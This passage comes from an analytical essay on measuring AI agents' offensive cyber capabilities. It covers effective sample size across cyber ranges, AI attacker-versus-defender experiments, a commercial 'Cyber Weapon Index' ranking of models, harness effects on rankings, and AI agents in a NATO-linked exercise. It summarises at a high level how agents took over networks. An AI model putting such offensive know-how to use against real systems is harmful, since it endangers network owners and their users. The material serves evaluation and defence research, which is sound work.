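Much of this matters less for judging whether the models have crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other criteria, it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI said that its results support this rating for both Astra models. One clear success is enough to show that a model has this capability, so runs two to twelve add little to the case. The starting position matters more, because an attack that begins with a foothold skips the first stage. The rating may still be correct, but the evidence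 from Zero Energy would be stronger if one of the runs had started without a foothold.

All of these runs also took place on one network, so they cannot show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get through another company's equally careful defences.

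## Ranges with several scenarios and active defenders

A test on several networks can show how much a result depends on the choice of network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open set of eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, and 15 web applications that contain 110 vulnerabilities. On the ranges, the agent receives only the address of an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as possible. Some ranges also have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

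### Eight ranges, three runs each

The study tested six AI systems, each a model with a harness, in three independent runs per setting. A run on a range could last up to 500 steps or two hours, and the software reset the targets between runs. The table gives the share of targets that each system took over on the ranges.

| Model | One attempt | Average of three | Taken in any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
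| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 leads by every measure, but the order of the other models depends on the measure. Qwen came second and Opus tied for fourth on one attempt, while Opus came second on the three-run average. Opus's average is uncertain because it leaves out 12 attempts that Opus refused for safety reasons. If those refusals were concentrated on particular ranges, its average covers a different mix of ranges from the other models' averages. GLM-5.1's runs lasted 111 minutes on average, so the two-hour limit probably stopped many of them, and a faster server might have raised its score.

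The web application results show the instability in more detail. GPT-5.5 found 31 different vulnerabilities in three runs, 17 of them at least twice. Its average score of 16.06% corresponds to 53 finds in total, counting repeats, so it must have found five vulnerabilities in all three runs, 12 in two runs and 14 in only one. A tester who ran it once would have missed many of the vulnerabilities it can find.

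Liu and colleagues' charts for the ranges, like AISI's, show bands from the worst run to the best. Many of the bands are wide, even though the worst and best of three runs are typically only 1.7 standard deviations apart. In one run, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a standard hacking toolkit and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

Results also differed greatly between ranges, with the best agents taking over nearly everything on some and getting no further than the entry point on others.

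### What thirty runs are worth

Suppose testers run an agent m times on each of k scenarios and want to know its average success rate on networks of that kind. As in Miller's split, the variance of a single result is the sum of B, which comes from the choice of scenario, and W, which comes from chance. The correlation r = B/(B + W) is the share of the variance that comes from the choice of scenario. It is 0 if all scenarios are equally hard, and 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same scenario.

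The average over all km runs has a variance of B/k + W/(km). If every run used a new scenario, the variance would be (B + W)/(km). The first is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as the second. This ratio is the design effect, which Kish proposed for surveys in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). The km runs are therefore worth only this many independent ones, their effective sample size:

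km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

| How testers spread 30 runs | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, once each | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 scenarios, 3 runs each | 21.4 | 15 | 11.5 |
| 3 scenarios, 10 runs each | 10.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 scenario, 30 runs | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed k/r, however often testers repeat the runs. At r = 0.5, repeated runs on a single range give at most as much information as two independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports an extreme case in which language models graded the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten grades gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent grades.

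Nobody has published a good estimate of r for whole cyber ranges. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured it on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. It was between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.74, because models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues caution that agents with tools need separate treatment. Their method gives an r of about 0.42 for GPT-5.5's results on 110 web vulnerabilities. A value of 0.5 is therefore plausible for ranges, but is still an assumption. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that r depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on the agent's consistency, so it would also change with the test.

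The discount applies only to claims about other networks, so ten runs on The Last Ones still count as ten runs in claims about that range. Zhou and colleagues found that an interval that pools all runs was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Repeating runs is still useful because a new scenario usually costs much more than another run. For a given budget, the best number of runs per scenario under Zhou and colleagues' formula is √((W/B) × (cost of a scenario / cost of a run)). If r is 0.5, W equals B, so with scenarios at $20,000 each and runs at $200, the best number is ten.

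### The same attacker with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) varied the defender experimentally. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked several networks, first unopposed and then against an AI defender. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics.

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform where attackers collect flags, which are pieces of data that prove access. MHBench sessions lasted an hour. The other two were commercial ranges from CYBER RANGES, one modelled on an enterprise and one on a military intelligence exercise. On the commercial ranges, the defender got a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full documentation of the network.

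| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one machine defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Small network, all machines defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Large network, one machine defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| Large network, all machines defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise range | 11 of 13 hosts | 6 | 11 |
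| Military range | 16 hosts | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55%, but this range leaves out the weaker defences in their tables, against which the attacker took 60% to 85% of the targets. They also write in their introduction that the attacker's success fell from 100% to 0% on both MHBench networks, but on the large one it started at 67%.

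The zeros on MHBench overstate how well the defenders did. On the large network, they set every machine's firewall to reject traffic, which made all the servers unreachable. That blocks an attacker, but it would also cut off the company's customers. Such a team would have lost most of its availability points in Locked Shields, and the Swedish experiment on Crate penalized defenders for every machine they shut down. A flag count has no such penalty, so defenders can get the best score by making the whole network unreachable.

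On the enterprise range, the attacker took 11 hosts in one undefended session and 6 in the other, where crashing workstations held it back. It also took 6 in one session against the Opus defender, so the defender reduced the count only if the first undefended session is the baseline. The time the attacker needed to take over the network rose from about four hours to twelve, which is somewhat better evidence that the defender helped, but this too comes from one defended session.

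Differences in running time weaken the military comparison. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the range, and one undefended session of about four hours yielded only three hosts. The two defended sessions ended after seven hours and under five hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. The alias2-mini defender never detected the attack, and it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts stopped the attacker, so this result of zero is poor evidence that the defender was effective.

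The paper lists one session for each defender model on each commercial range. It acknowledges that the variation between runs "requires statistical evaluation rather than single-run assessments". The undefended sessions on the military range varied widely, yielding 3, 8, 3 and 16 hosts, though some of that variation may be due to the different agent set-ups being tried out.

Fixed defences are easier to study on many tasks. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) compares agents on the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls on and off. The tasks test whether an attacker can keep its access to a system. With the controls on, success rates fell by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The controls respond the same way each time to the same action, so they add little variation between runs, and using many tasks makes the result depend less on any single task. But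 because the controls do not adapt, the comparison does not test what happens when a defender notices an intruder and changes its plans.

### Twenty experiments on two ranges

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reported 20 more experiments on the same enterprise and military ranges. The attacker was always Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each of the five profiles was run once against each of the two defenders on each range. The table shows how many hosts the attacker took over.

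| Attacker profile | Enterprise, Opus 4.6 defends | Enterprise, alias2-mini defends | Military, Opus 4.6 defends | Military, alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Balassone and colleagues classify all ten enterprise experiments as compromises and all ten military ones as successful defences or stalemates. However, the attacker took two hosts in one enterprise experiment, counted as a compromise, and in one military experiment, counted as a defence. In the military case, the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended. The paper's rule for a compromise requires control of either the whole domain or at least three hosts, and the enterprise case seems to meet neither condition. Reclassifying it would leave nine compromises in the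 ten enterprise experiments and none in the ten military ones, which is still a very large difference.

If the range alone decides who wins, r is 1. With ten experiments on each range, the effective sample size for claims about networks in general is then 20/(1 + 9 × 1) = 2.

Two observations are too few to show why the ranges differed. Balassone and colleagues attribute the difference to network topology, because the military range is divided into well-separated segments. They may be right, but passwords could also explain it. The enterprise range had default passwords on its security tools, while strong passwords helped stop the attacker on the military range in April. Balassone and colleagues also call changing the preset passwords the most effective defensive action. To separate the explanations, testers would need to compare versions of one network that differ only in segmentation or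 only in passwords.

The study also had no undefended runs. Attackers had about five and a half hours, far less than the 48 hours that the military range had taken without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers were repeating the same scans by the end. Even so, some of the ten "defended" results might have been the same without a defender.

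The design is better suited to comparing the two defenders on the enterprise range, where the network stays the same. Against all five profiles, alias2-mini lost more hosts than Opus 4.6, with averages of 9.8 and 4.6 hosts respectively. Treating the profiles as five paired repeats gives a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 8.4 for the difference. The paper nevertheless calls the two defenders strategically equivalent, because both lost every enterprise experiment and neither clearly lost a military one.

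Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the agent software. One works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both ranges, and the April paper had three authors from that company. The June paper declares no competing interests. Both companies gain from the conclusions that ranges need AI defenders and that a small model can fill the role, though this does not make the host counts wrong. It would be valuable for a group without a product to sell to repeat the work.

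### Separating runs, scenarios and models

A hierarchical model estimates the effects of scenarios and AI models together, instead of pooling all the runs. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework for this that they developed at UK AISI. In a simple version for cyber ranges, each run succeeds with probability p, and

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + model effect + scenario effect

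The left side is the log-odds, which puts the probability on an unbounded scale so that effects can be added. If the overall level is 0, an average model succeeds half the time on an average scenario. On a hard scenario with an effect of −1.5, its chance of success falls to 18%, while a strong model with an effect of +1 has a 38% chance on the same scenario. The remaining variation is chance within the run, since a run with a 38% chance of success still either succeeds or fails. Adding a term for each pairing of model and scenario would allow for a model being unusually good on Windows networks, for example.

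The model assumes that the scenario effects follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The more an agent's results differ across ten ranges, the wider the curve and the less certain the prediction of the agent's success rate on an eleventh.

Each scenario's estimate also draws on results from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time across many ranges but in all three of its runs on one range. In the beta-binomial, a simpler relative of this model, the 40% average counts as much as 1/r − 1 additional runs. At r = 0.5 that is one run, so the estimate for this range is (3 + 0.4)/4, or 85%, instead of 100%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the beta-binomial as the principled method and treats using the effective sample size in an ordinary binomial formula as a rough approximation.

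One of Luettgau and colleagues' examples resembles the two-range problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning rate because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two areas. Its interval is wide enough to cover both because there are only two areas, even though each has more than a thousand answers.

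In another example, agents attempted each task ten times. They solved many tasks in all ten attempts or in none, according to *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the work. A beta-binomial model, which allows for such extremes, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial model.

The framework can handle fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but with only two ranges, the estimated width of the bell curve depends heavily on the prior, the analyst's starting assumption about likely values. With one run per combination, as in the 20 experiments, no model can separate chance from an attacker profile's particular advantage against one defender on one range.

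Luettgau and colleagues declare two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is also risky with small samples. Under a flat prior, one success in one run gives an interval from 22% to 100%, which contains the whole interval for 40 successes in 100 runs. These models would count as equivalent, although one of them has run only once. An interval for the difference between their success rates would show this uncertainty.

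### What an adaptive defender changes

An AI defender can create openings that an undefended range does not have. In the April enterprise session, the Opus defender changed the administrators' passwords but left a default password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new password in the logs of the defender's commands. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments in June, the attackers took over the tool for managing the company's computers and used it to send their own commands. Scripted attackers like the one on Crate do not look for such openings.

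Defenders also make mistakes like those in human exercises. In April, alias2-mini locked itself out of its own machine after four hours by switching off password logins before setting up a key. The attackers were less realistic in that they made a lot of noise even when told to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder.

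An active defender adds variation because it may choose a different plan in every session. Against the Opus defender on the enterprise range, the number of hosts lost ranged from 2 to 8, with a standard deviation of 2.4, which includes any differences between the attacker profiles. With that much variation, detecting with 80% power a difference of two hosts between two defenders would take about 23 runs per defender. Testers would also need to restart the defender for every run. If ten attacks face the same defender session, one early mistake, such as a forgotten password, can affect all ten, so the runs are not independent.

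Human exercises have opponents who adapt, but organisers cannot repeat them under the same conditions. With AI on both sides, testers can have adaptive opponents and still repeat the exercise. Before each run, they could choose at random between no defender, a fixed set of rules and an AI defender, and penalise every defender for the services it interrupts. The undefended runs would show what the attacker can do alone, and comparing the AI defender with the fixed rules would show how much of its benefit comes from adapting.

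Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect ranges with AI defenders to stay difficult, because better models will improve both sides. This also makes results harder to compare over time. Attackers' success rate could stay at 30% for two years while both sides become far more capable. To measure progress in attack, testers would have to run each new attacker against the same version of the defender.

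## The Cyber Weapon Index, comparing models when the attack software also varies

On 2 September 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American company that sells technology to defence and security agencies, published *The Offensive Frontier*, which introduced the Cyber Weapon Index. The index ranked nine American and nine Chinese AI models as attackers on a simulated company network. Each model controlled an attacking machine by itself, issuing one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. But Booz Allen also reported that a model near the bottom of the ranking performed about as well as the leader once it had a harness built for attacks.

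### How the index scores an attack

Half of the index measures how far a model gets into a network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The seven stages run from scanning the network to gaining administrative control of all of it. Each model tries both with a stolen employee credential and from outside with no credentials. The scorers rely on network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model gets no points for falsely reporting success.

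The other half measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in compiled software without its source code. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw, and the other uses a large library in real use with a genuine, unpublished flaw. The index is the average of the two halves. The table shows part of the first ranking.

| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Attack | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
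| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Full control | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Full control | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Moving between machines | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Full control | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | Full control | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | Stealing credentials | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | Initial access | 13 |
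| 18 | Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | None | 4 |

Booz Allen repeated each combination of model and condition but does not say how many times. With the stolen credential, Mythos took full control in every attempt. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would start at 15.8% if there were two attempts and at 69.2% if there were ten. The number of attempts also affects the "furthest stage" column, because a model with more attempts has more chances to get far by luck.

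Mythos leads by enough that its first place is probably reliable. The order of the four models scoring between 36 and 38 means very little, and it depends on weighting the two halves of the index equally. On the attack score alone, Muse Spark would rise to second place and Kimi K3 would fall to eighth.

The scores are also hard to reconstruct. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out a contradiction about the genuine flaw. Booz Allen writes that all nine frontier models in that test scored zero, but also that Anthropic's models identified the flaw and Mythos could exploit it. Eight of the 18 models also have a zero for finding flaws overall, although Booz Allen says models of every kind performed close to the maximum on the planted flaw.

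### Later editions and the company's interests

The first table was out of date within a week, and an addendum of 9 September supersedes it where the two differ. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) interprets the new charts as showing that two models, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, reliably reach full control and that three others do so occasionally.

By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had extended the index to 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-6.1 Sol fourth and Ember-1 fifth. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came seventh and raised the highest Chinese attack score from 47 to 70. Opus 5 took full control in every attempt under both conditions, yet the highest American attack score was still 86. Taking full control every time therefore earns at most 86 points, and Booz Allen does not explain what would earn the other 14.

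Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. On the day it released the index, it also launched Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous AI attackers, and reported that such methods had cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests (Booz Allen, 2026). It also works with OpenAI, whose models it ranks. Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*, reported their partnership in June. Both interests give readers a reason to want the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

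Booz Allen recommends binding deadlines for critical infrastructure operators to prove that they can contain AI attacks, a national programme for testing models, and controlled access to strong models for American defenders. It also expected most of the models to match Mythos within six months. Scores from one network at one time cannot show that this forecast is right, and the case for deadlines depends on costs and risks that the test did not measure.

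### What the harness did for Claude Sonnet 5

Booz Allen writes that Claude Sonnet with an attack harness "rivaled" Mythos, but gives no score for that combination. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5 and says the harness closed a 67-point gap. That figure is just the difference between the two models' original scores, 80 and 13.

The gain on the index may have been smaller. Sonnet 5 scored zero for finding flaws, and Booz Allen discusses the harness mainly as a way to complete an intrusion. If the harness raised Sonnet 5's attack score from 27 to Mythos's 86 but left its flaw-finding score at zero, its index would be 43. That would move it up 11 places to fourth in the first table, still 37 points behind Mythos.

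| Model | Index alone | With an attack harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | "Rivaled" Mythos, no score |
| Claude Mythos | 80 | No result |

Booz Allen concludes that a harness can matter as much as the model, or more. The bottom right cell is important for judging this because Mythos already took full control in every attempt with a credential, so it had little room to improve on this test. On a harder network, Mythos with the same harness might be far ahead of Sonnet 5 again.

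Booz Allen also does not say how many attempts the pairing made or whether it had the stolen credential. If engineers developed the harness on the test network, some of the gain could come from their knowledge of that network and would disappear on another. The finding is still plausible, though the size of the effect is unknown, and it is a good reason not to treat a low rank in the first table as evidence that a model is safe.

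### Changing only the model

In a controlled comparison, testers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they can attribute any difference in results to that change. To compare models as attackers, they need to fix at least the six conditions in this table.

| Condition | In the Cyber Weapon Index |
|---|---|
| State of the range | Same networks for all models, resets not described |
| Starting access | Two fixed conditions, with and without a credential |
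| Instructions | Same objectives for all models |
| Tools | One attacking machine, no tool menu |
| Token and time budget | Not stated |
| Safeguards | Differ between models |

Booz Allen deliberately used two starting conditions with different levels of access, which is a strength of the design. On Zero Energy, by contrast, a misconfigured router gave the agents more access than AISI intended. The index combines the attack scores from Booz Allen's two conditions. Publishing them separately would show how much a stolen password helps each model.

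The index's clearest weakness is that it does not treat safeguards consistently. In October, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because Booz Allen did not have privileged accounts with their providers, and the published list marks such models with an asterisk. AISI avoided such refusals in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* by switching off the safeguards of all three models. Leaving safeguards on for every model would also be consistent, but a ranking that mixes the two settings does not show what the models can do or what the public can get from them.

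Budgets can also change how models rank, as on The Last Ones, because a limit can stop slow models early. Although Booz Allen describes its set-up as free of scaffolding (a harness), some program still has to pass each command to the machine and return the output. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists other choices built into such software, including how it handles errors, when it condenses earlier text and when it stops. Booz Allen's models therefore shared a minimal harness, which can still suit some models better than others.

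### How a harness can reverse a ranking

A harness and a model interact when the harness helps some models more than others. If a harness added the same amount to every model's success rate, the choice of harness would not affect the ranking. In this invented example, model A plans well without help, while model B hacks well but loses track of long tasks. The elaborate harness keeps a plan and a list of stolen passwords for the model.

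| Model | Thin harness | Elaborate harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

Model A leads Model B by 30 points with the thin harness and trails it by 15 with the elaborate one. Switching to the elaborate harness raises A's score by 10 points and B's by 55, so the interaction is 55 − 10 = 45 points. Without the interaction, B would also have gained 10 points and stayed 30 points behind.

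*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in such a table into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. A model's effect is its average across harnesses minus the overall average. Here the overall average is 51.25%, A averages 55% and B averages 47.5%, so the model effects are only +3.75 and −3.75 points. Excluding variation between repeated runs, the model accounts for 3.5% of the variation, the harness for 65% and the interaction for 31%. The models' averages are close only because A's deficit in one column partly cancels its larger lead in the other.

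Detecting an interaction takes many runs because the estimate combines random error from all four cells. With ten runs per cell, the standard error of the interaction in this example is 29 points, so the experiment would often miss even a true interaction of 45 points. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 33 runs per cell, or 132 in total. An interaction half as large would take about four times as many.

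*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows the difficulty with real data. It tested whether four models followed a bank's rules of conduct with each of five harnesses, using 156 cases per pairing. qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first with a harness that reviewed its answers (93.6% correct) and last with one that made it search for the policy (82.1%). Another model, deepseek-v4-flash, tied for first with the search harness and was last or tied for last with three others. But even with 3,120 cases in total, the test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

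Other studies found the order of models more stable. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on AI research tasks with three harness settings and found the same order in all three. The harness mainly affected how consistent the runs were. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. However, its statistical model has no term for the interaction between model and harness, so it cannot show whether the order of particular models changes with the harness.

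These results are compatible. Established coding harnesses do similar jobs, so swapping one for another should rarely change the order of models whose scores are far apart. Booz Allen made a much bigger change, comparing almost no harness with one built for the task. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* gives an intermediate case from software repair, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point difference can easily reorder models whose scores are close.

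### A common harness or the best one for each model

The argument for a common harness is that it isolates the effect of the model. If two models use the same software and one does better, the gap can't be due to better-engineered software. A common harness also lets testers track progress from one model to the next.

But a shared harness can still favor one model. *Beyond Final Scores* used Claude Code, Opus's native harness, as its shared harness. When Kimi used its own developer's harness instead, its average score rose by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' ranking stayed the same, but it might have changed if their scores had been closer.

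The argument for testing each model with its best harness is that attackers are free to do the same. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber use between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the software attackers build around a model is a better way to identify the most dangerous attackers than their technical skill. The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, but the finding supports testing models with the kind of software that serious attackers use. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that earlier models with a good harness and a few more iterations could already do much of what Mythos does.

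Picking the harness with the highest score tends to overstate a model's success rate. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 30% with each of seven harnesses, and a tester gives each pairing ten runs. The best of the seven will score about 50% on average, through luck alone. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of runs and measuring its success rate on new ones, preferably on other networks. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did something similar with ten models, seven harnesses and 274 general tasks. Choosing a harness for each model beat choosing one for all of them, even on tasks that weren't used to make the choice.

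Engineering effort is harder to equalise. If a team spends three months on one model's harness and an afternoon on another's, the difference in scores partly reflects the team's own work. Booz Allen has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so its result for Sonnet 5 does not show how those models would compare with Sonnet 5 if their harnesses were similarly optimised. Testers could give every model the same engineering budget and publish that budget.

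The common harness seems better for judging which model is stronger, and the best available harness for judging danger. Some comparisons support neither judgment. RAND gave Claude Code, running 2026 models, hacking challenges that people with AI assistance had generally struggled with in an earlier study. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour. The model, the harness and the human's role all changed between the two studies, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them.

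### Why an exercise score belongs to the whole team

A military exercise resembles a test in which each model runs with its best harness, because blue teams bring their own people, tools and methods. Each country enters the strongest combination it can prepare, and the score measures that combination. This is reasonable because the country would use the same combination to defend itself in a real attack.

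The score cannot show whether the people or their tools were responsible for the result. To find out, organisers would need to have two teams swap tools and play again, and each team would need months to learn the other's tools.

AI testers can make the swap in an afternoon. Testing every combination of 18 models, two harnesses and two starting conditions ten times takes 720 runs.

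## Crossed Swords 2026, AI agents inside a live exercise

In November 2026, operators at Crossed Swords, a yearly NATO-linked exercise, built AI agents and used them during play. CCDCOE organises Crossed Swords and also runs Locked Shields. The security company mnemonic, which took part in 2025, describes Crossed Swords as mainly offensive, whereas Locked Shields concentrates on defence.

The 2026 edition took place in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries. According to CCDCOE's announcement, which Mark (2026) reprints in *NATO Conducted A Cyberattack Exercise Called “Crossed Swords”*, command staff practise managing cyber operations and technical specialists practise carrying them out. Both groups also practise coordinating with physical military action, and the organisers integrated the exercise with one for special forces.

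Participants built, deployed and evaluated their agents in Daybreak, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists Daybreak's uses as reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, and finding and fixing vulnerabilities. These uses are defensive, but *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the agents as part of offensive training. OpenAI also helped the operators, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026).

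CCDCOE does not appear to have published any results, so it is unclear how many agents the teams built, what the agents attacked, how often they succeeded or how people and agents divided the work. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, mentions an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. That could mean that a person approved every command, or that a person set a goal and read the outcome hours later.

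### The planning experiment of 2025

*Exercise Crossed Swords*, a set of slides by Dall and Hladky, gives more detail about the previous edition, which they directed. About 240 people took part, organised around two cyber headquarters that planned operations and directed offensive units. The staff planned first without AI and then with it. They ran openly available language models on their own small server, and the models could look up passages in the scenario, the background books on the fictional countries and NATO's planning doctrine.

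Dall and Hladky reported that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, but that checking the output for errors and gaps takes expertise. A fair estimate of the time saved would subtract the time spent checking.

The fixed order is a bigger problem for measurement because the staff already knew the scenario by the second session. In an invented example, AI saves one hour and familiarity with the scenario saves two.

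| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours without AI | 3 hours with AI |
| B | 5 hours with AI | 4 hours without AI |

Testing only group A would make AI seem to save three hours, while testing only group B would make it seem to add an hour. The true saving is the average, one hour, so experimenters use both orders and assign people to them at random. Dall and Hladky called their work initial experimentation, and a fixed order is good enough to learn whether the software works and what staff ask it.

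### What a live event can show about people and agents

An exercise provides evidence about how well people can direct an agent, which is missing from tests like The Last Ones because they leave people out. The weak points are likely to be the handovers, when a person gives an agent a task or takes one back.

For example, an operator might supervise ten agents that each ask for approval every ten minutes. If a proper check takes two minutes, the operator has 20 minutes of checking to do every ten minutes. Either the agents wait or the checks get shorter, and under pressure people may well shorten the checks without telling anyone. Observers could see this happen, and the system's logs would record how long each approval took.

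Logs can also show whether the approvals did any good. Suppose agents propose 100 actions and reviewers later establish which were right.

| Agent's proposal | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |

The operator stopped eight of the 20 wrong actions and also blocked eight good ones. This may be worthwhile in an attack, where hitting the wrong network can do far more harm than missing an opportunity. Deciding afterwards which proposals were right is the main difficulty. The white cell could make this easier by using injects to plant a few known errors in the agents' reports and counting how many the operators catch.

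Commanders have less direct access to the evidence than operators do. An agent's guess that a server is undefended may be stated as fact in a summary sent to headquarters and then become an assumption in the plan. Observers who sit with the staff can trace the claim to its source and find out whether anyone checked it.

An exercise can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Dall and Hladky raise the possibility of national AI agents competing with each other. Even allied agents could interfere with each other, for example if one changes a password that another is using. The 2025 edition also included the Authentic Digital Emblem, a digital counterpart of the red cross that marks protected systems. An agent might attack a marked hospital server because nobody had told it what the emblem means. One such case would show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

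Participants' impressions are weaker evidence. The Maryland National Guard quotes a 2025 participant who said the mix of strategic decisions, AI-assisted execution and contact with infrastructure owners felt like a real national defence operation. This supports the exercise's realism but does not show that the AI helped.

### Why the exercise cannot give a success rate

Measuring a success rate requires a known number of attempts from the same starting point. In a live exercise, an operator who sees an agent stall will probably give it a hint, restart it or finish the task by hand. That makes it hard to tell how many attempts the agent made or whether it succeeded on its own. The operators' evaluations during the week may have shown that the agents worked on that network, but not how often they would work if run again.

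An exercise of this kind also cannot show what difference the agents made. The effect of AI on a team is its result with AI minus the result it would have had without it, and each team produces only one of these. Adding a second team without AI would help a little, but the two teams would also differ in skill.

Whether people and agents work well together is a separate question, which requires a third result. Suppose operators alone reach 40% of their targets, agents alone reach 50%, and the two together reach 45%. Together they do five points better than the operators alone but five points worse than the agents alone. If they reached 60% together, they would be better than either alone. A live exercise with AI provides only the combined result, which isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

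### Hack The Box and the teams that chose AI

Competitions have more teams. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, has published figures from two of them. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports both sets.

In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, teams could register accounts for AI agents, and 54 teams registered 93 such accounts. These made up 2.7% of all accounts, submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points. Strong teams were much more likely to register an agent account.

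| Final place | Teams | Teams with an agent account | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 25 | 17 | 68% |
| 26 to 100 | 75 | 16 | 21% |
| Below 100 | not given | 21 | unknown |

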